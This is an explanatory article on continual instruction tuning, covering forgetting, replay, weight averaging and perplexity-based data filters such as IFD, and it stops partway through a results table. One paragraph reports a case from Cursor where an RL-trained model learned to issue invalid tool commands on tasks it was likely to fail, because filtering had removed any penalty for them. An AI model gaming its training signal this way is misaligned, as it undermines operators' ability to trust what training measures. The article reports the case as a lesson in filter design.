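# Continual instruction tuning under shifting data: why fixed filters go stale and how adaptive filters work

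## Updating a deployed language model with new instruction data

Continual instruction tuning is the repeated training of a language model on new sets of instructions paired with good responses. Operators use it to keep a model up to date while it serves users. Each round takes computing time and can also damage the model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some systems therefore use a filter, a program that scores the new pairs and lets only some of them into training.

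A hospital might run an assistant on its own servers to answer staff questions about symptoms, prescriptions and discharge rules, and train it at the end of each month on several thousand new question-and-answer pairs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for medical consultation in Chinese, described in *Towards Automatic Continual Learning*. Their software generates question-and-answer pairs from patient records, filters them, trains the model, tests the result and deploys it without interrupting the service. They designed it for sites that prefer to keep sensitive data on an internal network.

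### How the training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Training relies on the same probabilities. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and takes the negative logarithm. This number is the loss. A probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0, while a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of about 4.6. The average loss over a text, put back through the exponential function, is the text's perplexity. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to an instruction $x$:

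$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})\right)$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question about a tablet is "Take with food", three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The exponential of that average, called the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at each step. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the answer's perplexity falls to about 1.7. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) caution in *Large Language Models* that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens in very different ways.

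What training changes are the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn input tokens into probabilities. For each weight, a procedure called backpropagation computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

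Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $\nabla L$ the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in this process, and an operator who keeps old checkpoints can restore one if an update turns out badly.

Developers first apply this procedure to very large amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining. Instruction tuning then uses the same loss on instruction-response pairs. People write some of these pairs, and stronger models generate others. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of instruction tuning, lists generation by stronger models among the main ways to build a dataset.

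Adjusting all the weights of a large model every month takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the setting Lin and colleagues chose for their 14-billion-parameter model, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 weights, 128 times fewer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, puts the usual reduction at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss in quality. The trained matrices form an adapter, a file small enough for the hospital to swap in or out without reloading the whole model. Because the original weights stay frozen, LoRA also tends to overwrite less of what the model had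 already learned.

### The problem, round by round

Number the hospital's monthly rounds from 1 to $n$. In round $i$ the hospital collects a dataset of $N_i$ pairs:

$$D_i = \{(x_{ij}, y_{ij}) : j = 1, \dots, N_i\}$$

The filter selects a subset $S_i$ of $D_i$. Training the deployed model, $\theta_{i-1}$, on $S_i$ produces a candidate checkpoint. The hospital then compares the candidate with the deployed model on a test. If the candidate does better, it becomes $\theta_i$ and goes into service. If it does worse, the old model stays in service and $\theta_i = \theta_{i-1}$, even if the data has changed that month.

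*Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives the usual statement of what the whole sequence should achieve. With $L_i$ as the loss on the data of round $i$, the aim is to find the weights that minimise the average over all rounds:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta)$$

The average in the formula can improve when the model gets much better at this month's questions but slightly worse at those of every earlier month, and a hospital may well object to that trade. A more awkward problem is that the sum includes losses on data the hospital may no longer have. Lin and colleagues assume that training in round $i$ has no access to the datasets of earlier rounds, as would happen if privacy rules required the hospital to delete them. A hospital that has kept its old pairs can mix some of them into later training, a technique called replay. It can seldom replay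 the text from which the model first learned language, because developers tend not to release their pretraining data, as Kumar (2025) points out in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*.

A filter's options also depend on whether data arrives in batches or as a continuous stream. If the hospital collects pairs for a month, it can rank them all and keep, say, the best third. In a stream, the software must keep or discard each pair before the rest arrive, so it needs a fixed threshold or a running estimate of what a typical pair looks like.

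Real systems fall between these extremes. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) built *MedKIT*, a benchmark of updates to cancer-treatment knowledge. They fed models new findings in 48 weekly batches and again in 98 daily ones, and the update methods ranked the same both times. But the weekly batches held only about six findings each, so the result is weak evidence about monthly batches of thousands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor describe a cycle that can deploy a new checkpoint every five hours. They use reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards derived from users' reactions instead of on model answers. They keep the cycle short so that the data comes from the same, or very nearly the same, version of the model that they are about to train.

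### What can change between rounds

Between March and April, the incoming data, the model, and the hospital's idea of what the assistant is for can each change independently.

Distribution shift here means a change over time in the kinds of instructions and responses that arrive. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that documentation practices, coding standards and patient populations drift at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, whose records they used. To measure the effect on tasks such as predicting readmissions, they trained on notes written up to May 2021 and tested on notes from later in 2021 and from 2024. The right answer to the same question can also change. For example, a doctor may ask in both March and April which of two chemotherapy regimens works better, and a trial published in between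 may reverse the answer.

Training changes the model. Even if April's questions were identical to March's, the April model has already trained on the March answers, so the perplexity of a given pair may have fallen from 4 to 1.7. The hospital may also replace the underlying model with a newer one, which changes every score.

The purpose of a deployed model can also change. A hospital that set up its assistant to answer prescription questions may later want it to predict which insurance claims will fail as well. Instruction pairs about insurance, previously worthless to the project, would then be among the most valuable. Perplexity does not reflect this change, because it measures only how well a model predicts a text. The operator has to account for the new purpose by changing the test that candidate pairs must pass or by giving the filter examples of the new task.

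### Why operators change the weights at all

As one alternative, the hospital could train a new model from scratch each time, with the new data included. Jiang and colleagues pretrained their own models, and a fairly small one, with a billion parameters, cost about $180,000 for roughly 30 days on 64 high-end processors. They consider that affordable for a large health system, and it may be as a single investment. Monthly runs would cost more than $2 million a year, and each would finish about when the next was due to start.

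The stronger alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the model's prompt. The hospital can then add a new guideline by adding a file to the collection. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), storing knowledge in weights makes updates expensive and answers hard to trace to their sources. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* reports that retrieval is now the default where a company's model must answer questions about documents it never saw in training.

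Thede and colleagues compared continued training with retrieval on five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Continued training, including LoRA variants, raised accuracy on newly published treatment comparisons by an average of 49 percentage points. The gain was 36 points when they paraphrased the question and 19 when they reversed the order of the two treatments. Retrieval with a standard keyword-search method gained 11 points. The search placed the right document among the top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models often used the evidence poorly when they did receive it. Over successive batches, the trained models lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates, although the best at retaining them, a method with replay, was still 30 points above its starting accuracy. The retrieval systems lost almost no accuracy on those earlier updates but were within 4 points of where they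 had started, so training still led, but by less. Neither approach brought a meaningful gain when the models had to apply a new fact in an open-ended treatment recommendation. Larger models and better search engines would probably help retrieval, so these results do not show that training is better in general.

Training is more clearly justified when the hospital wants a skill that no document contains, such as predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days. Jiang and colleagues tested general models on five such predictions without further training. On four of the five, the scores ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Their own billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning, beat the best general model on every task by between 1.7 and 23.7 points, although some of the general models were hundreds of times larger. The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek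 R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies which clarifying questions a retrieval system should ask when a user's request is ambiguous. Tuning a small model with a LoRA adapter raised its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, from 56.8% to 89.7%. This was higher than the score of the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given only a prompt.

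Most operators still don't tune the weights of the models they deploy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in depth and found that 14 used models exactly as the supplier delivered them. Five used fine-tuning on example responses and one used reinforcement learning. The teams said that tuning takes a lot of work and that they must repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new version of the base model. Most of the teams that did tune had specialised business knowledge to teach the model or clients with suitable training data. Strict limits on response time also seem to encourage tuning, since three of the four systems with such limits used tuned weights.

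Suppliers are also withdrawing fine-tuning services. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs, which will end any monthly update cycle on that service. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. This leaves continual updating mainly to operators who hold the weights themselves, either because they developed the model, as Cursor's team does, or because they downloaded an open one, as a hospital with private records might.

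### Where the filter sits and how it can fail

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes automated model improvement as a loop in which a system acquires data, selects from it, trains on the selection and refines its answers, with evaluation running alongside. The filter carries out the selection step. The data it removes has no influence on the next model, which is the starting point for the following round.

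A filter can keep an example from which the model learns nothing. If the assistant already answers questions about paracetamol doses correctly, a fiftieth version of the question is redundant, but the hospital still pays to train on it. An operator can find these mistakes fairly easily because the useless pairs are in the training set.

The filter can also reject an example that the model needed. Lin and colleagues drop responses below a minimum length, on the grounds that short ones often lack content. This rule is sensible on average, but it would also delete a correct two-word warning about a drug interaction. Such losses can affect some groups more than others. Jurafsky and Martin report that toxicity classifiers used to filter pretraining data wrongly flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

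At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every training example in which their model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Since the model was never penalized for these commands, it learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by putting the invalid commands back into training as examples of what to avoid. In instruction tuning, a model doesn't usually produce its own training data, so it has less chance to exploit a filter, but it still can't learn from the examples the filter rejects.

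Wrongly rejected examples are much harder to find than wrongly kept ones, because they are not in the training set and the monthly test compares only models trained without them. A hospital can check whether its rejects would have improved the model if it stores a random sample of them to train on later, but not if it deletes its raw data at the end of the month.

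## Forgetting and redundant data across updates

If the hospital's April test consists mostly of April's questions, nobody will notice that the new model has become worse at the dosage questions it learned to answer in January. To prevent this forgetting, an operator needs to know how it happens, how to measure it, and whether a filter can help.

### How new training damages old skills

A language model has no separate compartment for each skill. The same weights produce answers about drug doses and answers about discharge rules, so a training step for one also alters the other. Whether the alteration helps or harms depends on the two gradients. After a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on new data, the loss on old data changes by about

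$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

A model with only two weights might have a loss gradient of (2, 1) on new data and (−1, 1) on old data. One update on the new data with a step size of 0.1 lowers the new loss by about 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is −2 + 1 = −1, so the same update raises the old loss by about 0.1. The gradients conflict over the first weight, since lowering it reduces the new loss but increases the old one. The training program does not correct for this because, without old examples, it never computes the old gradient.

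Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. With each new task, accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When the team mixed in model-generated examples of the earlier tasks, the model kept all four skills. It had enough capacity for all four tasks, and forgot the old ones only because its loss no longer included them.

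Other models do run out of capacity. The same team pretrained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then tuned both on Spanish. The first could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, and a hospital with its own servers may well choose one.

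Over many steps, the tuned model's outputs drift away from those of the starting model. Researchers usually measure this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If the old model assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" on a question, and the new model assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

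In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use under dozens of settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The drift on the new task's prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They also used an image classifier small enough to train to completion many times, and there the drift accounted for 96%. The size of the change in the classifier's weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, because forgetting sometimes occurred after small changes and not after large ones.

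It would be convenient if drift on new prompts were enough, because the hospital could then monitor forgetting without keeping old data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that drift on the old prompts causes the damage, and that new prompts can stand in for them only when the two sets are similar. They prove that the average score on an old task can change by at most

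$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ the average drift per token on old prompts. For responses of 100 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, a drift of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The hospital still has to test old skills directly.

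### Measuring what the model lost

To measure forgetting, researchers test every skill after every round. Suppose the hospital teaches its model about symptoms in round 1, prescriptions in round 2 and discharge rules in round 3, with these accuracies in percent:

| Time of test | Symptoms | Prescriptions | Discharge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| After round 1 | 80 | 38 | 32 |
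| After round 2 | 84 | 78 | 35 |
| After round 3 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

The average accuracy at the end is 70%. The drop from the best earlier score is 19 points for symptoms (84 to 65) and 8 for prescriptions (78 to 70), or 13.5 on average. Many papers report backward transfer instead, which compares the final score with the score right after the skill's own round. With $a_{i,j}$ as the accuracy on skill $i$ after round $j$, and $N$ rounds:

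$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N}\left(a_{i,N} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

Here it is the average of −15 and −8, or −11.5. It shows less forgetting than the drop from the best score because it doesn't count the four points gained on symptoms in round 2.

Forward transfer measures how much a skill improves from earlier rounds, before the model trains on it. The score for prescriptions rose from 35 to 38 before round 2, and the score for discharge rules rose from 30 to 35 before round 3, so forward transfer averages 4 points.

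These numbers don't measure skills that the training sequence never taught, such as refusing a dangerous request. Chen, Razin and colleagues therefore also tested their models on tasks unrelated to the training, including two safety datasets.

### How much language models forget

The most common test for language models tuned on one task after another is TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks in a fixed order. The tasks are classifying opinions in Chinese social media posts, classifying central-bank statements, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions, solving two kinds of number problem, and simplifying German news. Each task has 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, according to *SAE-FD* (2026).

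In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the task sequence. Without any countermeasure, backward transfer was −10.85 points for Qwen3-8B, −13.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and −17.07 for Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test larger models or other task orders.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 28% on the central-bank statements, worse than guessing among the three possible answers. When the team mixed 1% of each earlier task's data into later training, about 50 examples per task, the same model ended at 70%. Fifty examples are hardly enough to reteach monetary policy, and TRACE counts a classification as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so the model had probably lost the answer format more than the knowledge.

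Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, read samples of forgotten answers by hand. They found that in tasks involving code, program execution and comprehension, more than 80% of the bad answers were unrelated to the instruction.

The source of the training responses also affects forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared supervised tuning on a larger model's responses with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, which rewarded correct ones. On arithmetic puzzles, supervised tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. On instruction following, supervised tuning produced a larger gain (25.2 points against 18.4) but a much larger loss on other tasks (27.8 points against 3.4).

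Both this team and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, which consists of responses produced by the model being trained. The model already gives these responses a fair probability, so it drifts less when it learns from them. Supervised tuning can also reduce forgetting this way. Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model generate new responses at the start of each pass through the data, then trained it on the correct ones with ordinary supervised tuning, and it forgot little or nothing. Responses generated only once, by the initial model, did not prevent forgetting as well.

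Luo and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting in general. They suspected that earlier tests used tasks already covered in pretraining, so they chose five recent image-and-text tasks that were unfamiliar to their base model. Reinforcement learning on these tasks in sequence caused substantial forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible forgetting from reinforcement learning, but only for instruction following and without a sequence of unfamiliar tasks, so the two results are compatible. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the training objective and its target outputs.

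The hospital's assistant learns from answers that staff or a stronger model wrote. Based on this evidence, such data is the most likely to cause forgetting.

### Replay

Replay mixes data from earlier tasks into the current training, so the updates again include gradients from that data. In the TRACE experiments, replaying 1% of each earlier task's data improved backward transfer to between −3.37 and −5.36. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share from 1% to 5% improved backward transfer only slightly, from −4.27 to −3.53, while 10% brought it to −1.37. Replay adds little computation at first, but the amount grows with the number of rounds. With equal monthly batches, replaying 1% of every earlier month adds 23% to the training in the 24th round.

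Other methods sometimes outperform replay. On the same benchmark with Gemma 2 9B, *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports a mean final score of 0.542 for 10% replay and 0.627 for O-LoRA. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter directions, so it has to store more with every task.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues improved on ordinary replay by keeping the old prompts but replacing the old answers. After each task, the current model answers earlier prompts again, a scoring rule ranks its answers, and the best are used in the next round of training. With 1% of the old data kept, this brought backward transfer to between −1.97 and −2.89. With 10% kept, ordinary replay had slightly higher final accuracy (66.08% against 65.92%), so the method helps most when storage is tight. The ranking is essential because replaying low-scoring answers led to more forgetting than ordinary replay. Ranking by the model's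 own confidence worked about as well on average but let through fluent wrong answers to number problems, so a hospital would want a better check before training on such answers.

InsCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, decides which old tasks to replay most. It turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between two tasks, which is the least total movement needed to turn one task's set of embeddings into the other's. When the model trains on task $i$, old task $j$ receives a share of the replay budget $\alpha$ in proportion to its distance $W_{j,i}$:

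$$\alpha_j = \frac{W_{j,i}}{\sum_{k<i} W_{k,i}}\;\alpha$$

With a budget of 600 examples and three old tasks at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the new data, InsCL replays 100, 200 and 300 examples from them respectively. The most distant task gets the most because training on the new data does least to preserve the model's performance on it. Within each task, InsCL favours instructions that GPT-4 has tagged with many rare topics.

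The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 16 groups of tasks in three different orders. They expressed each score as a percentage of what a model trained on that task alone achieved. Without replay, the average for earlier tasks fell below 65% by the end, while InsCL kept it above 90%. Random replay finished only 3 points behind InsCL, and the gap averaged 1.7 points across all stages. Random replay is therefore a sensible default for an operator without good instruction texts or a tagging model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Half-listen* that models can learn only the surface pattern of replayed instructions. Their method chooses replay data by masking key parts of an instruction and measuring how much information those parts provide about the response.

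All these methods need stored prompts, which privacy rules may forbid. Marek and colleagues avoid storage by having the model generate its own replay text. They gave a small Llama model only the start-of-text token, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. While teaching it a hardware design language, they penalised any change in its predictions on these passages, and forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks almost disappeared. The penalty requires running a frozen copy of the starting model on the replay text. A hospital would also have to check that the generated passages contain no patient details from earlier rounds.

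### Averaging weights and protecting important ones

An operator can also limit forgetting by changing the weights directly, most simply by averaging the old and new checkpoints. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) gives the new checkpoint a share of $1/t$ after task $t$, so that every task counts equally. This needs only one old checkpoint and almost no computation, but by the tenth round the new checkpoint makes up only a tenth of the average.

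Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Continual Instruction Assistant*, average during training instead. After every step $t$, they update a second set of weights, $\theta^*$:

$$\theta^*_t = \beta_t\,\theta^*_{t-1} + (1-\beta_t)\,\theta_t$$

With $\beta$ fixed at 0.99, the starting weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps but less than 1% after 500, so a fixed value protects old skills less when a round is long. The team therefore recomputes $\beta_t$ at each step from the latest gradients and weights. They tested it on an image-and-text model with 7 billion parameters, which learned eight datasets in sequence:

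| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Forgetting | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 28.74 | 37.29 | 61.36 |
| Fixed averaging | 48.09 | 16.24 | 62.30 |
| Adaptive averaging | 55.33 | 7.04 | 61.49 |
| Adaptive averaging with instruction groups | 64.64 | 1.93 | 66.33 |

Averaging thus removed most of the forgetting without harming new learning. It needs no old examples, only memory for the second set of weights and the previous step's gradients. The method in the last row also keeps a separate adapter for each group of similar instructions, about half as many adapters as tasks, and picks one when a question arrives. Much of the final improvement comes from keeping skills apart in this way, but the operator has to store and select the adapters for as long as the system runs.

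The first row also shows that freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. All eight datasets trained the same adapter, and training on later ones overwrote what it had learned from earlier ones. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA forgot more than full training while learning less.

Another approach penalises changes to weights that matter for old skills. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a term to the loss:

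$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\left(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{old},k}\right)^2$$

$F_k$ is the importance of weight $k$, estimated from the squared gradients of the old model's log-probabilities on old data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hospital could compute $F$ at the end of each month and then delete the questions. This requires extra gradient computations and two stored numbers per protected weight. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, EWC cut forgetting from 37.29 to 20.51 points but also reduced accuracy on new tasks from 61.36% to 54.68%. This is a worse trade-off than averaging gives, and it fits the finding that weight changes predict forgetting only moderately well. Luo and colleagues instead protect the weights that moved most in earlier rounds, which requires no old data. They report less forgetting with negligible overhead, although large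 movement indicates importance only roughly.

### Kinds of redundant data

Redundant examples come in several kinds that call for different detection methods. Exact duplicates are the easiest to detect. If staff submit the same question and answer twice, software can compute a short fingerprint of each text and drop the repeats.

Paraphrases have different fingerprints but similar embeddings, so the software can compare embeddings and keep one example from each cluster. But some paraphrases are worth keeping. In Thede and colleagues' cancer-treatment experiments, training helped less when the test paraphrased the question, which suggests a model needs training on several wordings before it can apply a fact reliably.

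Redundancy is harder to judge in synthetic data built from a few templates. A generator might produce 400 pairs by inserting drug names into "What is the maximum daily dose of ... for an adult?" The sentence pattern is redundant after a few examples, but each pair still gives the dose of a different drug. Embeddings can miss this difference. Wang and colleagues found that examples with a long instruction and a short input had practically identical embeddings. A replay method that chose examples by clustering these embeddings picked many near-duplicates and did worse than random replay in all three training orders. A duplicate filter built on the same embeddings could make the opposite mistake and delete one drug's dose as a copy of another's.

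The last kind of redundant data is material the model learned in an earlier round, which a filter cannot detect by inspecting only the new batch. Suppose two hospitals receive the same April batch, but only one has already trained its model on those answers. A filter that looks only at the batch must make the same selection for both hospitals, even though the pairs are redundant for one and new for the other. The filter needs information about the model, such as its perplexity on each answer.

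The hospital cannot reliably identify redundant examples from a list of everything it has trained on. The model may have learned a fact from pretraining data, which the list would not include, or it may have learned the fact in January and forgotten it by April. In the second case, repeating the example is useful.

### Whether removing redundant data reduces forgetting

Dropping redundant data reduces the number of updates. At 128 pairs per step, one pass over 6,000 pairs takes 47 steps, or 32 if the filter removes 2,000 of them. The model might forget less as a result, since it has fewer steps in which to drift.

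The number of training steps is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Marek and colleagues tuned the same small models to the same loss on Spanish at different learning rates (step sizes). The runs with smaller steps needed many more of them but forgot less English. Forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move, and examples the model already knows move them little. Each token pushes the model's output scores with a strength proportional to one minus its probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 pushes with a strength of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.125 pushes with a strength of 0.875. When the filter removes learned material from a mixed batch, it therefore removes the examples that were changing the model least.

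Filtering out low-perplexity pairs may also remove accidental replay. For example, a familiar question about paracetamol in the April batch keeps training the model on an old skill. Chen, Zhu and colleagues deliberately add examples whose answers the model already gives with high probability, and these reduce forgetting. If a filter discards every low-perplexity pair, only unfamiliar material remains, and nothing in the batch counteracts the conflicting gradients.

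The claim is more plausible for duplicates of new material. Fifty copies of one new guideline push the weights repeatedly in the same direction, so removing 49 of them should limit both the drift and the risk that the model memorizes the wording. This remains an inference, because none of these experiments removed duplicates and then measured forgetting. The TRACE results suggest that a batch without duplicates can still cause severe forgetting, because its examples contain nothing about the earlier tasks.

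An operator who removes redundant data should therefore use part of the freed space to replay old data. In the hospital's case, 60 old pairs would take up 3% of the space freed by discarding 2,000 pairs. The replayed pairs must bypass the redundancy filter, which would otherwise remove most of them because the model already predicts them well.

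## How a filter scores an instruction example

Keeping the pairs whose answers have the highest perplexity is a poor way for the hospital to find pairs its model hasn't learned yet, because perplexity also depends on the answer's wording. A list of billing codes is hard to predict whatever the question. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on the pairs with the highest loss, which ranks pairs exactly as perplexity does. These models did clearly worse than a model trained on all the pairs. They proposed the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score instead, which compares the answer's perplexity with and without the instruction.

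### Instruction-following difficulty

The software runs a scoring model over the response twice, once after the instruction and once with no instruction, and divides the two perplexities:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

Suppose a nurse asks when a patient should take a certain tablet. The collected answer has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 6 when it follows the question. Its IFD is therefore 6 / 8 = 0.75, which means the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer by a quarter.

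If the perplexity after the question were 2, the IFD would be 0.25. The question already makes the answer predictable, so the model has little left to learn from the pair. An IFD near 1 means that the question barely helps. If the perplexity after the question were 10, the IFD would be 1.25. The answer would then be harder to predict with the question than it is alone, usually because it doesn't fit the question. Filters therefore tend to discard examples that score 1 or more and keep the highest-scoring of the rest. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of code in a hardware design language, uses 1 as its limit because that value follows from the definition and needs no tuning.

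The preference for high scores depends on the assumption that a model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and mainly needs practice in following instructions, as Li and colleagues argue. If so, the pairs on which the instruction helps least should give the most practice.

A high IFD score means the instruction has little influence on the response, but this is easy to get backwards. Lin and colleagues, who use IFD in their medical system, write that a high score shows a strong influence, even though they use the standard formula. Their filter still keeps the usual pairs, those scoring between a minimum and 1. But an operator who relied on their explanation might think that low-scoring pairs are generic and high-scoring ones depend on their instructions, and so misjudge what the filter removes.

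Li and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring 5% of Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 pairs that researchers generated with an OpenAI model. The most common requests were to rewrite a sentence (155 cases) or edit one (89) in the lowest group, and to write a story (119) or generate one (98) in the highest. An edited sentence repeats most of the words in its instruction, whereas a story can be written in many ways, so the score partly measures how open-ended a request is.

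The formula also has two versions. The 2023 study divided the average losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. For the nurse's question, this gives 1.79 / 2.08 = 0.86. Another answer with perplexities of 1.5 and 2 would have the same perplexity ratio, 0.75, but a loss ratio of only 0.58. Both versions exceed 1 for the same pairs, but they can rank the other pairs differently, so an operator can't reuse a threshold from one version with the other.

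### Replacing the scoring model with a small proxy

In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B to select its own training data. They first trained it briefly on 1,000 varied pairs to give it some ability to follow instructions, then used it to score the rest. They trained a fresh copy on the top 5% of Alpaca and another on the top 10% of WizardLM, a set of 70,000 more complex pairs. GPT-4 rated both above models trained on the full datasets. Human judges compared the Alpaca models on 100 instructions and preferred the one trained on the top 5% 49 times and the one trained on the full dataset 26 times. Models trained on random selections of the same size did worse than those trained on the full data, and models trained on the pairs with the lowest IFD did worst of all.

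Selection lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.5% for Alpaca and from 37.8% to 33.1% for WizardLM. In a later run with the larger Llama 2 13B, accuracy rose slightly. Still, the losses should worry a hospital, because a filter that improves the quality of open-ended answers may remove facts.

Scoring every pair twice with a model of 7 billion parameters is slow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, replaced it with GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and did not train it further. They compared its IFD ranking with that of Llama 2 7B using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how many of the larger model's top pairs appeared in GPT-2's selection:

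| Dataset | Rank correlation | Shared pairs in the top 5% | Shared pairs in the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

Chance alone would give overlaps of 5% and 15%. The two models ranked the examples in broadly the same order, but their top 5% selections had fewer than half of their examples in common.

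GPT-2's selection was still useful. The team calculated a winning score by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of test prompts and adding 1, so a score above 1 means the model trained on the selected data beat the one trained on all the data. When Llama 2 7B was trained on 5% of Alpaca, it scored 0.94 with random selection, 1.13 with GPT-2's selection and 1.30 with its own selection. Scoring the dataset took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with Llama 2 7B. Selection by a proxy with 1.5 billion parameters led to a score of only 1.06, but the test had about 200 prompts, so small differences between proxies may be noise.

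The team also found that typical IFD values were similar across models of different sizes, although the perplexities varied widely. An IFD threshold is therefore easier to transfer from a large model to a small one than a perplexity threshold.

### Whether small models rank data as large ones do

Researchers have since repeated the test with newer models. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, selected 5% of the Alpaca pairs with GPT-4 answers and averaged the results over eight benchmarks:

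| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
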